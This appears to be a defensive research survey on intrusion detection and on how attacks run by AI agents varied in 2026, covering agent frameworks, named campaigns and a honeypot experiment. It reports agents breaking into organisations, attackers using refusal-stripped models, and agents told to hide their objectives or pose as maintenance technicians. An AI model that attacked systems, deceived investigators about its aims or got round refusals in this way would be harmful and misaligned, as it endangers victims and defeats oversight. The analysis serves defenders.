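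Kolbitsch and colleagues argued that malware authors would find the graphs hard to evade, because rewriting a program's methods takes considerable manual work and is hard to automate. That was reasonable in 2009, but AI agents have since made such work much easier.

### One program, many behaviours

A behavioural signature made in a laboratory works only if the malware behaves similarly on its victims' machines. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how similarly malware behaves across real users' machines. They used records of 7.6 million runs of Windows programs that an antivirus company collected in 2018 from 5.4 million computers in 113 countries. Users had started the programs themselves, and the antivirus software could not tell at the time whether the programs were harmful. In 2019 the researchers used later antivirus verdicts to identify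 2,424 malicious files, 1,621 potentially unwanted ones (such as adware) and 22,443 harmless ones. Each file had run on at least ten machines.

An average run contained 150 actions, such as creating a file or changing a Windows setting. To measure how much one file's behaviour varied between machines, the researchers calculated the interquartile range of its action counts. This is the difference between the counts one quarter and three quarters of the way up when the runs are ranked by number of actions. It is zero if the middle half of the runs all have the same number of actions. The table shows the range for the median file of each type.

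| | Malicious | Potentially unwanted | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 59 | 19.25 | 8 |
| Files created | 33.9 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Windows settings changed | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |

The Ramnit worm shows how the same malware can behave differently on different machines. If it started without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, it used a flaw to gain them, which left dozens of extra traces. On other machines it skipped this step. Many laboratories analysed malware on Windows 7, so an analyst could easily have built a signature from traces that most victims' machines would never show.

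In malicious programs, details such as file names varied even more than the number of actions. This was also true of harmless programs across machines, but on a single machine their details were consistent. The researchers compared runs a week apart using the Jaccard index, which is the number of values two runs share divided by the number of distinct values across both. For the folders in which a program created files, the median was 0.9 for harmless programs and 0.2 for malicious ones. For the file names, the medians were 0.5 and 0.

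Malware's behaviour also changed over time. After a week, a typical malicious program had dropped about six of its earlier actions and added one. Some actions disappeared because a program needn't create a file that already exists. Other differences reflected changes outside the program. One program kept running after mid-April 2018 but could no longer download the files it had been fetching, and a remote-control tool began installing ten additional files in early April.

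This variation made behavioural signatures less reliable, but they were still useful. For 61% of the malicious files, no complete command appeared in the same form on a second machine. That is a problem for Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, because 23% of its signatures matched exact commands. But when the researchers split the commands into pieces, the share of files with no recurring piece fell to 10%. Pieces of file names from a single run recognised, on average, 82% of the same file's other runs. With runs from three machines, this rose to about 90%, and further machines added little. Analysts needed four machines for commands and seven for folder paths.

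Grouping malware into families was also less reliable. Avllazagaj and colleagues took four runs of each malicious file and grouped all the runs with a widely cited clustering method. For a third of the files, the method put runs of the same file in different groups, an error that an analyst with only one run per file would not have noticed.

The study covers less variation than defenders now face. It left out files seen on fewer than ten machines, which excluded all malware that changes in every copy. It also had no network records, where the researchers expected even more variation. The programs it studied had fixed code, and their behaviour varied with their surroundings, their users and the servers they contacted. After an intrusion by an AI agent, an analyst can't simply run the same file on two more machines to find out what stays constant.

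The results still offer some hope for detection. Malware varied more than ordinary software, and Avllazagaj and colleagues suggest that unusually large variation in the files a program creates could be a warning sign for defenders who monitor many machines.

### How well can any detector do?

A short calculation shows when varied behaviour actually helps an attacker. Suppose that every event on a file server is one of four types, with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

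| Event | Normal activity, N | Malicious activity, M | M − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens one of the user's own files | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Opens a shared file | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Copies a database | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 |
| Deletes backups | 0.00 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

A detector is a rule that determines the set of events, S, that raise an alarm. The *true-positive rate*, M(S), is the share of malicious events that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate*, N(S), is the share of normal events that do. A good detector has a high M(S) and a low N(S).

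Adding an event x to S increases the true-positive rate by M(x) and the false-positive rate by N(x), so it widens the gap between the rates only if M(x) is greater than N(x). The defender gets the largest gap by including exactly the events that meet this condition, which here are copying a database and deleting backups. The true-positive rate is then 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, the false-positive rate is 0.05, and the gap is 0.65.

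This largest possible gap is the *total variation distance* between M and N. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no events in common. Since the probabilities in each column add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel out, and the distance is half the sum of their sizes:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(M, N) = ½ Σ |M(x) − N(x)|.

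The limit applies to every detector that uses these records, including misuse detectors and the most sophisticated machine learning. It depends on how much malicious activity as a whole overlaps with normal activity, and has no term for how much attacks differ from one another.

In one extreme case, each attack does one thing chosen at random from a million that no legitimate user ever does. A defender who has catalogued 1,000 of them would recognise the next attack only 0.1% of the time. But the total variation distance between attacks and normal behaviour is 1, so an anomaly detector with a complete record of normal behaviour would catch every attack without a false alarm. In the opposite case, attackers do exactly what legitimate users do, in the same proportions. The distance is 0, and the defender can do no better than guess, even if every attack is identical to the last.

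Variety therefore defeats matching to known attacks, but it defeats anomaly detection only to the extent that the attacks overlap with normal activity.

Real defenders don't know M or N exactly, so they usually do worse than the limit. They can raise the limit by changing what they record. Forrest's detector recorded that a program had opened a file but not which file, so opening a mailbox and opening the password list counted as the same event. Recording the file name can separate the two distributions further, but it also makes normal behaviour look more varied, so the defender needs more data to learn it.

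An attacker may instead try to disguise an intrusion so that it looks normal to the detector. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, introduced the term *mimicry attack* for this and showed that such attacks could defeat one published system descended from Forrest's work. Mimicry is a more serious problem for anomaly detection than novelty is, but it restricts what the attacker can do. In the example above, no legitimate user ever deletes backups, so an attacker who wants to delete them can't make that event look normal. It is much easier to disguise the reading of documents that the stolen account opens every day.

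### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a detector with a gap close to 1 between its detection rate and its false alarm rate can be nearly useless, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. If its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the others, the gap is 0.989, but the company gets about 10,000 false alarms a day and only about 10 real ones.

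- True alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes each, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to check a single day's alarms. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one real alarm every ten days. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in a million.

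Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, was making this point when networks were much smaller. The *base rate* is the proportion of events that are malicious, and people tend to forget it when they hear that a test is 99% accurate. If I means that an event belongs to an intrusion and A means that it raises an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

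P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)].

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers, a million records a day and two intrusions that each affected ten records. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every malicious record, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson thought staff would stop taking alarms seriously well before the share of real ones fell that low, though the evidence came from power stations and factories because nobody had yet run experiments on this in computer security.

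The defender can do better by combining events from the same account. Suppose the company's 10 million daily events come from 10,000 accounts, with 1,000 events each, and all ten malicious events come from one account. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an ordinary account produces about one false alarm a day, while the compromised account produces about eleven alarms. If the company investigates only accounts with at least eight alarms in a day, it will almost certainly catch the intruder. If false alarms are independent, it will investigate an innocent account only about once every ten days.

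In practice, alarms aren't independent. An employee who starts an unfamiliar project might set off twenty in a morning. Grouping alarms is also less effective if the intruder spreads its actions over several accounts. Still, an intrusion usually takes many steps, and a defender who judges each step separately wastes much of the evidence.

### Why the results disappoint in practice

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but organisations used few of them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), arguing that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity and relies on them to cover all the important kinds.

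Sommer and Paxson saw other difficulties specific to security. Mistakes can do serious harm, whereas a poor book recommendation does a shop almost none. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong, and researchers have little realistic data for testing. When a detector flags something unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack, a fault or a harmless change such as a new printer. Sommer and Paxson still thought machine learning could be useful for security. They recommended that researchers choose a narrow task, know exactly which attacks they want to find and work out why their detector produces the results it does.

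Some criticism of particular detectors was too broad. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) pointed out that nearly all the work after Forrest's paper had overlooked the difference between the original method, which checks pairs of calls, and a later one that checks complete sequences. The original raised significantly fewer false alarms on well-studied data, but they acknowledged that it might be easier to fool through mimicry. Its definition of normal behaviour is more tolerant, which generally makes imitation easier.

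When Avllazagaj and colleagues trained an existing anomaly detector on one run of each harmless program, it flagged most other harmless runs as suspicious. Training it on many runs from different machines reduced the false alarms, though it caught less malware than its developers had originally reported, probably because the new data included obscure programs that behave more like malware.

Many recent detectors are designed to give analysts the context that Sommer and Paxson found missing. They build a *provenance graph*, which records how programs, files and network connections interacted. If a browser downloads a file, the file starts a program and the program contacts an unknown server, the graph shows the whole chain, even if each step looks ordinary by itself. A machine-learning model then searches the graph for unusual parts.

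The published scores are often nearly perfect, but independent evaluations give several reasons to doubt them. *PIDSMaker* (2026), which puts eight of these detectors into a common framework, reports that the same system can perform quite differently when training starts from different random numbers, yet most studies report a single run. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of published results, points out that a security team can't tell from a high score how often the detector will raise an alarm. Some evaluations also credit a detector for flagging something close to the attack in the graph. The audit found cases in which precision looked high under this rule although few of the alarms pointed to anything labelled as part of the attack.

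Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, retested representative systems on public datasets. Several raised an alarm during an attack but identified too few of the programs involved for an analyst to investigate it. The systems' ranking also depended on the dataset. Their own reference model clearly beat the other learned systems on only one of the main datasets, the one with the most detailed records.

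Provenance graphs should still help against an agent that varies each step but has to get from its entry point to its target, because they preserve the connections between steps. But a near-perfect score on a public dataset is weak evidence that a detector would work against such an agent on a busy company network.

### When the organisation runs agents too

All these methods need normal activity to be reasonably stable, but organisations are changing it by giving AI agents legitimate work. An organisation's own coding agent and an intruding agent may both read hundreds of files in a few minutes and run a script that nobody has seen before.

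At first, introducing agents will probably cause more false alarms. Suppose that agents produce 5% of the events at the company with 10 million daily events, and that its detector, trained on people, flags 2% of the agents' actions. The agents would cause 10,000 false alarms a day, on top of about 9,500 from everyone else.

Retraining the detector to accept agents' behaviour as normal reduces false alarms but can also hide attackers. In the file server example, if half the normal events came from agents that open their own files 10% of the time, open shared files 40% of the time, copy databases 50% of the time and never delete backups, the mix of normal activity would change. Copying a database, previously a fairly good sign of an attack, would rise from 5% to 27.5% of normal events. The total variation distance between malicious and normal activity would fall from 0.65 to 0.425, even though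 the attackers' behaviour hadn't changed.

The company would do better to keep separate records of normal behaviour for people and agents, as Forrest and colleagues did for different programs. The distance for people's accounts would still be 0.65. For agents' accounts it would be only 0.30, because deleting backups is the only event more common in attacks than in the agents' own work. Separate records protect people's accounts only if the company knows which accounts belong to agents.

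Some agents may be easier to monitor than people. An agent that only processes invoices has no reason to open the payroll database, and its normal behaviour might be almost as narrow as sendmail's. A general-purpose assistant that does whatever its user asks is much harder to monitor, and a new model or a new set of tools could suddenly change its behaviour.

A company that introduces agents has to collect new examples of normal behaviour for its anomaly detector just when its staff are least sure what normal looks like. If an intruder is active while the company is collecting them, the detector may learn to treat the intruder's behaviour as normal. Axelsson warned that an attacker could teach a detector to accept malicious activity as ordinary, and *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), a study of provenance-based detectors in industry, considers intruders who were inside before the detector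 was installed.

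## How much do attacks by AI agents differ?

How well these methods work depends on how much AI agents vary from one attack to the next. The intrusions of 2026 varied much less than they could have. Agents constantly changed their commands and internet addresses, but they mostly used common tools against old weaknesses, and many ran on the same freely available software.

### Where the differences come from

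Some variation is random. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with the same task can therefore write different commands, get different results and choose different next steps.

Small differences add up quickly. Suppose that an agent makes 20 choices during an intrusion, and each time picks the usual command with probability 0.9 and an unusual one with probability 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If the options at one step have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent instances make the same choice with probability

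p₁² + p₂² + …

Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and at each step the agent independently chooses the usual command 90% of the time and a single alternative 10% of the time. Two attacks then match at any given step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They match at all 20 steps with probability 0.82²⁰, or about 2%, so a defender who looks for an exact repeat of an earlier attack will usually miss the next one. But each usual command appears in 90% of attacks, so a rule that looks for any 10 of the 20 usual commands will miss fewer than one attack in a million. The rule is only useful if legitimate users rarely run 10 of those commands.

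Other differences have more specific causes. The operator can use the prompt to set a goal, forbid certain actions or demand secrecy. An instance's memory of what it has read and done affects what it tries next. So does feedback from the target; an agent that finds a database without a password, for example, doesn't need to guess one. Models differ in how they program and plan, and some refuse to attack. The harness determines which tools an agent has and how many instances share the work.

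Several factors also tend to make attacks alike. Instances of one model share weights (the numbers it learned in training) and therefore have the same tendencies. Attackers who download the same framework get the same tools and division of labour. Most attackers want money, data or lasting access, which limits how an attack can end. Many victims also run the same software with the same flaws.

| Cause | Effect on variety | Layers it mainly affects |
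|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Increases it | File bytes, commands and, over many steps, their order |
| Prompt | Increases it | Objectives, tools, order of steps |
| Memory | Increases it | Commands, order of steps |
| Feedback from the target | Increases it | Commands, tools, order of steps |
| Different models | Increases it | File bytes, commands, order of steps |
| Different harnesses | Increases it | Tools, servers, order of steps |
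| Shared weights | Reduces it | File bytes, commands, order of steps |
| Shared frameworks | Reduces it | Tools, order of steps |
| Similar goals | Reduces it | Objectives, final steps |
| Common flaws in victims' systems | Reduces it | First steps, and the commands that exploit the flaw |

None of these causes removes the cost of new servers and accounts, although a harness can switch automatically between those it has.

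### Malware that consulted a model

In November 2025, Google described two malicious programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that queried a language model while they ran. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, malware that generates code or commands this way can constantly alter its signature. In practice, much of both programs stayed the same.

PROMPTFLUX was a script that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the script's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. It was designed to save the new version in the Windows Startup folder so that it would run again after a restart, and one variant was meant to rewrite itself completely every hour. Its dependence on Gemini and its use of the Startup folder did not change. Google considered it an experiment. Its author had disabled the function that updated the script, and it had not been shown to be able to break into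 a victim's computer or network.

The Russian military hackers known as APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program sent fixed requests to an open-weight model from the Qwen family, which returned Windows commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. The wording of the commands could vary, but the program's file, its requests and the kind of data it collected stayed the same. A defender with a copy of the file could therefore still block it by its hash.

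Neither program was much of an agent, because neither used the result of one step to decide on the next. Attackers have since moved on to agents that direct an intrusion from outside the victim's network, as in the JadePuffer extortion attack of June 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) recalls that Google noted in September that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompting to agentic workflows. By the end of October, Google was publishing advice on recovering from such intrusions. In mid-November, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its subtitle that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

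Meanwhile, attackers continued to use AI to write ordinary malware. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, reports that existing behavioural detection can stop this malware before it executes. McBroom's employer, Palo Alto Networks, sells such detection, but the claim is plausible because malware written by AI doesn't necessarily behave differently from malware written by people.

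### One framework, many attackers

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and within weeks both criminals and spies were using it without anyone's permission. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective.
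2. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks.
3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools.
4. The framework records what they find, and how far they have got, in a graph that all the agents share.

ARTEX's graph fills with facts about one victim, so the plans for two victims soon diverge. The operator can also choose which language model to use. But every copy divides the work in the same way, and Cisco Talos found that frameworks of this kind rely on free, widely used tools such as the network scanner nmap.

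The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but it kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) counts ARTEX's consoles, the web pages operators use to control it. Between 1 June and 24 November, researchers found 8,427 consoles exposed to the internet, 90% of which appeared after the withdrawal. They could find them because every version, including translations and renamed copies, displayed the same icon in the browser tab. About three-quarters also used the default port number, which tells a computer which program should receive a connection.

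Many of those consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and the count includes a console twice if it changed address. Still, other evidence suggests that attackers have converged on a few frameworks. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators identified about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably been using since October, and that most hosted ARTEX or similar tools.

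Attacks look more varied to the victim than to the owner of the console. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 modified versions. The Hacker News reports that for each burst of password guesses, the agents changed their user-agent string, the label that identifies a browser, and that they replaced blocked addresses within minutes. In other respects they behaved the same across versions, for example by making sign-in attempts exactly one second apart. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* also lists recurring features, including strings containing "zz" and identifiers that leaked from the framework's planning.

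### Two hundred targets and one backdoor

A single campaign shows more clearly what changes between targets. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes how a group linked to China combined ARTEX with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Trent's summary of the findings in *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), one ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of the organisations and continued working inside them.

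The route through the network varied, and when one path failed, the agents planned another. The techniques varied too, but none was new. Some attacks exploited systems that accepted unsigned sign-in messages. Others used management services that required no password, or keys that came from a 2022 copy of a mail server and that the victim had never replaced.

Other parts of the campaign recurred. The letters "artx" appeared in commands, a folder name and the names of cloud account roles. The operator used the same backdoor, BLOODALCHEMY, in the confirmed intrusions, although the agents could have written a new one for each victim. The intruder at Lockheed Martin in 2009 also kept the same backdoor.

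Some of the variation came from the operator rather than the agents. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. If the operator hadn't given that instruction, agents using the same model and framework would have chosen different machines. We can't tell from campaigns like this how much each cause contributed, because the victims, the instructions and sometimes the models all changed at once.

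### Other campaigns of autumn 2026

Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, studied more than ten campaigns that took place between July and September. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that the attackers used standard tools but left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in every campaign, the attackers first exploited a flaw in a web application to install a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on the server. They then handed the intrusion over to an agent. This shared beginning may partly reflect which campaigns Unit 42 chose to study.

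The agents' later activity differed a lot in scale. One agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 unique commands, while another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. A count of unique commands exaggerates the variety of an attack, because listing the contents of 50 folders takes 50 unique commands but only one technique. The agents also repeatedly put section headings and notes on their reasoning into their scripts, which a hurried human attacker would be unlikely to do.

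Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes how one person in Taiwan used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The victims, which included banks, universities, gambling sites and emergency services, had little in common. In the confirmed breaches, the attacker stole medical and personal data. All the attacks used the same group of agents and several open-source testing platforms. Each agent had its own role, though the roles sometimes overlapped.

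BOSSAI shows how model choice can make attacks more alike. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them, and some Chinese open models refused too. The operator had to use *abliterated* models, which are open-weight models modified to no longer refuse. These were less capable and made many mistakes. If most attackers meet the same refusals, they will choose from a smaller set of models than legitimate users do, and their attacks will have more behavior in common. But not every attacker meets those refusals. VAPOR PANDA got DeepSeek and a commercial model to do plenty of work.

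The operator had also told the agents not to bother him or her, and they sometimes made decisions that a person probably wouldn't have. For example, they skipped a military base in Honduras because they considered it outside the scope of their task. Decisions like this can make an attack stop for no obvious reason.

In October, somebody used another open-source framework, CyberStrikeAI, mainly against Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises an analysis of the attacker's server by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division. The framework split the work, from finding flaws to stealing data, among 44 agents and tested the defences of at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. It could generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese, so the attacker could tailor the text that victims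 saw. But it produced a report in the same format for every organisation, with an index of evidence.

That uniformity helps an investigator who gets hold of the server, but the victims never see the reports. They see the weaknesses the attacker used to get in, and those were familiar too. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not Only ARTEX", 2026) compares this operation with two others in which people did more of the work. In all three, the attackers got in through the same kinds of openings as before, configuration mistakes and outdated systems exposed to the internet.

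### The same model, 2,400 times

Researchers need to run many agents against the same target to separate the agents' own variation from differences between victims. In *Stinging the Swarm*, Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026) sent 2,400 agents to attack a *honeypot*, a decoy system built to attract and record attackers. The honeypot simulated a water pump controller, which stores its settings in numbered slots called registers. An attacker can damage the pumps by writing dangerous values to these registers.

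A gate in front of the controller checked each request. It let agents read registers but blocked them from changing important settings or writing to registers that didn't exist. When the gate classified an agent as hostile, it secretly redirected the agent to a copy of the controller that accepted every write. Its writes appeared to succeed, so the agent often continued, and the researchers recorded what it did. They also gave it forms, disguised as routine device diagnostics, with fields for its identity, its software and the registers it had changed.

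All the agents used the same abliterated version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model and had the same destructive objective. They differed in what the researchers told them about secrecy, with 600 agents in each of four tiers:

| Instruction about secrecy | Redirected to the copy | Volunteered an identity before that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 100% |
| Never reveal the instructions or objective | 55% | 32% |
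| Beware of honeypots and trust only register data | 12% | 0% |
| Pose as a maintenance technician if questioned | 8% | 96% |

An agent was redirected only if it kept attacking after meeting resistance, so the middle column is a rough measure of persistence. It ranges from 8% to 55%. The model, objective and device were identical, so a few sentences in the prompt had a large effect on how long the attack lasted. The agents also explained themselves differently depending on the prompt. Agents with no secrecy instruction and agents warned about honeypots openly described their destructive aims, while the others claimed to be doing maintenance.

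But all 2,400 agents began by reading a register, whatever their instructions. Of the 21,098 writes that the researchers observed, 19,330 (92%) carried the value 65,535, the largest number that fits in a register. A simple signature for that value would have caught most of the writes in all four tiers.

The agents acted so uniformly mostly because their shared objective told them to read the first registers and then write maximum values to every register they could reach. The figures show that a prompt can make thousands of agents behave alike, but not that agents with a vaguer goal, such as disrupting the water supply, would independently choose the same method.

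The agents' answers on the forms are more informative, because nobody had dictated them. The researchers collected 1,621 forms, on which the agents named their software in only nine different ways but gave 86 different lists of registers they had changed. Dell'Omo and Voltani conclude that defenders quickly learn which tools a group of agents uses but keep discovering more of its targets. Even the lists were repetitive, however. If every form included one, 1,535 of them (95%) repeated an earlier list.

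The software names are also weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. All nine named the same Python library, which Dell'Omo and Voltani treat as an involuntary disclosure of the attacker's real tools. But a model doesn't automatically know which version of a library its harness uses, so some agents may have guessed a popular one. In that case the answers would reflect a habit of the model, which might recur even if the attacker switched to different software. The agents also gave their invented employers generic names, such as "ABC Corporation" and "Example Organization".

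In a preliminary study of 360 agents, researchers compared direct questions with requests that looked like part of operating the device. Only agents with a cover story disclosed genuine information when asked directly. The disguised requests got answers in every tier, from 48% of agents warned about honeypots to 98% of those with a cover story. Ordering agents to keep quiet changed what they said in conversation much more than what they entered into a machine.

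None of the agents' writes changed the real (but still simulated) controller. The gate let through 1,427 writes that it classified as harmless or that were stop commands, and the controller's check on permitted values rejected all of them. This was a fairly easy test of the controller's check, because most of the agents tried to write the most extreme value possible. An attacker who chose a harmful value within the normal range would be harder to stop.

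Dell'Omo and Voltani acknowledge that results from one model and one simulated device may not apply to others. The agents also had only two tools, for reading and writing registers, which left them few ways to differ. A more capable agent on a company's network can choose among hundreds of programs and machines, so its attacks will probably vary more than these did.

### Which layers differ today

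Together, the experiment and the campaigns suggest that agents vary the lower layers of an attack much more than the upper ones.

| Layer | Does it differ between instances? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| File bytes | Often for new scripts, less for malware that the operator supplies | VAPOR PANDA reused one backdoor |
| Commands | Yes in their wording, less in their purpose | About 800 unique commands in one Unit 42 case |
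| Servers and accounts | Addresses differ, often within a single attack | ARTEX agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes |
| Order of steps | Mainly in the middle of the attack | Agents found new paths when blocked, but Unit 42's cases all began with a web shell |
| Tools | Little | ARTEX and Unit 42's attackers relied on standard tools |
| Objectives | Little within a campaign | Operators set them for all their agents |

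The conclusion about file bytes is the least certain. An agent that writes a script from scratch will rarely produce exactly the same file twice, but the campaigns provide little direct evidence of how often agents write their own scripts rather than run existing programs.

The evidence may also make attacks look more alike than they are. Much of it comes from careless operators. VAPOR PANDA's controller intermittently exposed its files, TrendAI analysed servers that attackers had left open, and Acronis could examine BOSSAI's whole infrastructure. More careful operators might vary their attacks more between victims and be less likely to appear in reports. And researchers identify a campaign by what its attacks have in common, so if an agent's attacks on two victims had nothing in common, researchers would probably record them as unrelated incidents.

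Some of the similarities would also be easy to remove. An operator could change ARTEX's icon, its default port or the letters "artx" in a few minutes, and many probably haven't bothered because their attacks work anyway. The agents' reliance on old weaknesses to get in would be harder to remove, because attackers would have to find new ones. They have little reason to do that while so many organisations leave the old ones open.

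## What is shared threat intelligence worth against one-off attacks?

Most shared threat intelligence consists of IP addresses, domain names and file hashes, which are the parts of an attack that an agent can change most easily. Even before agents, this kind of sharing was slow and missed most attacks. Defenders have less practice sharing information that stays useful when every attack brings new files.

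### From one victim's logs to another's block list

Suppose that an analyst at a bank finds a strange program on a server. A warning might reach a second bank like this:

1. The analyst takes indicators from the first bank's logs, such as the program's hash and the address it contacted.
2. The analyst uploads the program to a security vendor. The vendor runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated test machine, and notes any other addresses it contacts.
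3. The vendor adds these indicators to a *feed*, a list that customers' systems download regularly. The bank may also tell its industry's sharing centre, which warns the other members.
4. The second bank loads the feed into its firewall, which starts to block the addresses.

Each stage takes time. The first bank may not notice the intruder for a while, and its lawyers may want to approve what it shares. The second bank may check an indicator before using it, because blocking the wrong address can cut staff off from a website they need. If an agent directed the intrusion from outside and left no program behind, the analyst has nothing to upload at step 2.

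Galloway and colleagues timed the later stages by submitting a harmless program to 30 vendors. Each time it ran, the program looked up a domain name that encoded details of the machine, such as its manufacturer and amount of memory. It also produced a copy of itself that carried this record. If a vendor passed the copy to another company, the next lookup revealed both machines, so the researchers could follow the program from company to company through about 1,600 runs.

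The program usually ran for the first time within five minutes of submission. More companies began running it between an hour and four weeks later. Some vendors blocked it within an hour, but others took up to ten days. Vendors might respond faster to real malware, since this program did no damage and carried a disclaimer. But the measurement leaves out the time before the first victim submits anything.

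Many vendors also rely on each other. Five of the nine antivirus companies took files from sharing platforms, but only one contributed any. An analyst who sees five vendors flag the same domain as malicious may therefore be seeing one vendor's verdict copied by the other four. If each vendor flags 10% of harmless domains, all five will flag the same harmless domain once in 100,000 cases if they judge independently, but once in ten if four of them copy the fifth.

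### What the feeds missed before agents

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, mostly from December 2017 to July 2018, and found little overlap. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of those listed for guessing passwords and over 97% of those in each of the other four categories, which included malware servers and spam. Almost none of the 944,257 entries in the largest hash feed appeared in any of the other seven.

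Low overlap could mean that each feed specialises in something different, so the researchers also tested coverage directly. They used an internet telescope, a block of about 16 million mostly unused addresses. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning the whole internet. Over three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed about 10%.

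Indiscriminate scanners are among the easiest attackers to notice because they contact almost everybody. A shared threat intelligence feed is likely to do worse against an intruder who attacks one company once.

The feeds were also late. Most of the scanning feeds had a median delay of one to three days after the telescope first saw an address, and one took almost nine. Blocking every listed address automatically would have caused trouble, because one malware feed included an address used by GitHub and another included one used by Dropbox.

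Expensive feeds had similar problems. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors, using access obtained through a customer. High-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year at the time. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average their indicators for a group overlapped by only 2.8% for IP addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for file hashes. When both listed the same indicator, the second vendor did so more than a month after the first, on average. That delay is a shaky estimate because it comes from 16 cases where one vendor was first and 28 where the other was.

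The overlap gives a rough idea of how much the vendors missed. In the second half of 2018, vendor 2 listed 13% of vendor 1's indicators, and vendor 1 listed 1.3% of vendor 2's. If each list were a random sample of everything there was to find, vendor 2 would have found about 13% of the total and vendor 1 about 1.3%. Together they would have found

1 − (1 − 0.13)(1 − 0.013) ≈ 14%.

Real lists aren't random samples. This estimate is too low if the vendors see different attacks because their customers differ, and too high if their lists overlap more because they copy from the same sources. Still, the true figure would have to be several times larger than the estimate before a customer could rely on the two feeds to catch most attacks.

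Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about coverage. They also used the intelligence to understand attackers, search their own networks for intruders and inform business decisions. A report that explains how a group of attackers works can still help with all of this after the group has stopped using the addresses listed in it.

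Sharing among peers sometimes works better. A team leader at an oil and gas company told the researchers that warnings quite often came earlier from other companies in the sector than from paid vendors. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large sharing community that published a list of malicious domains. Abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the whole list, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community was therefore most useful when it focused on something new.

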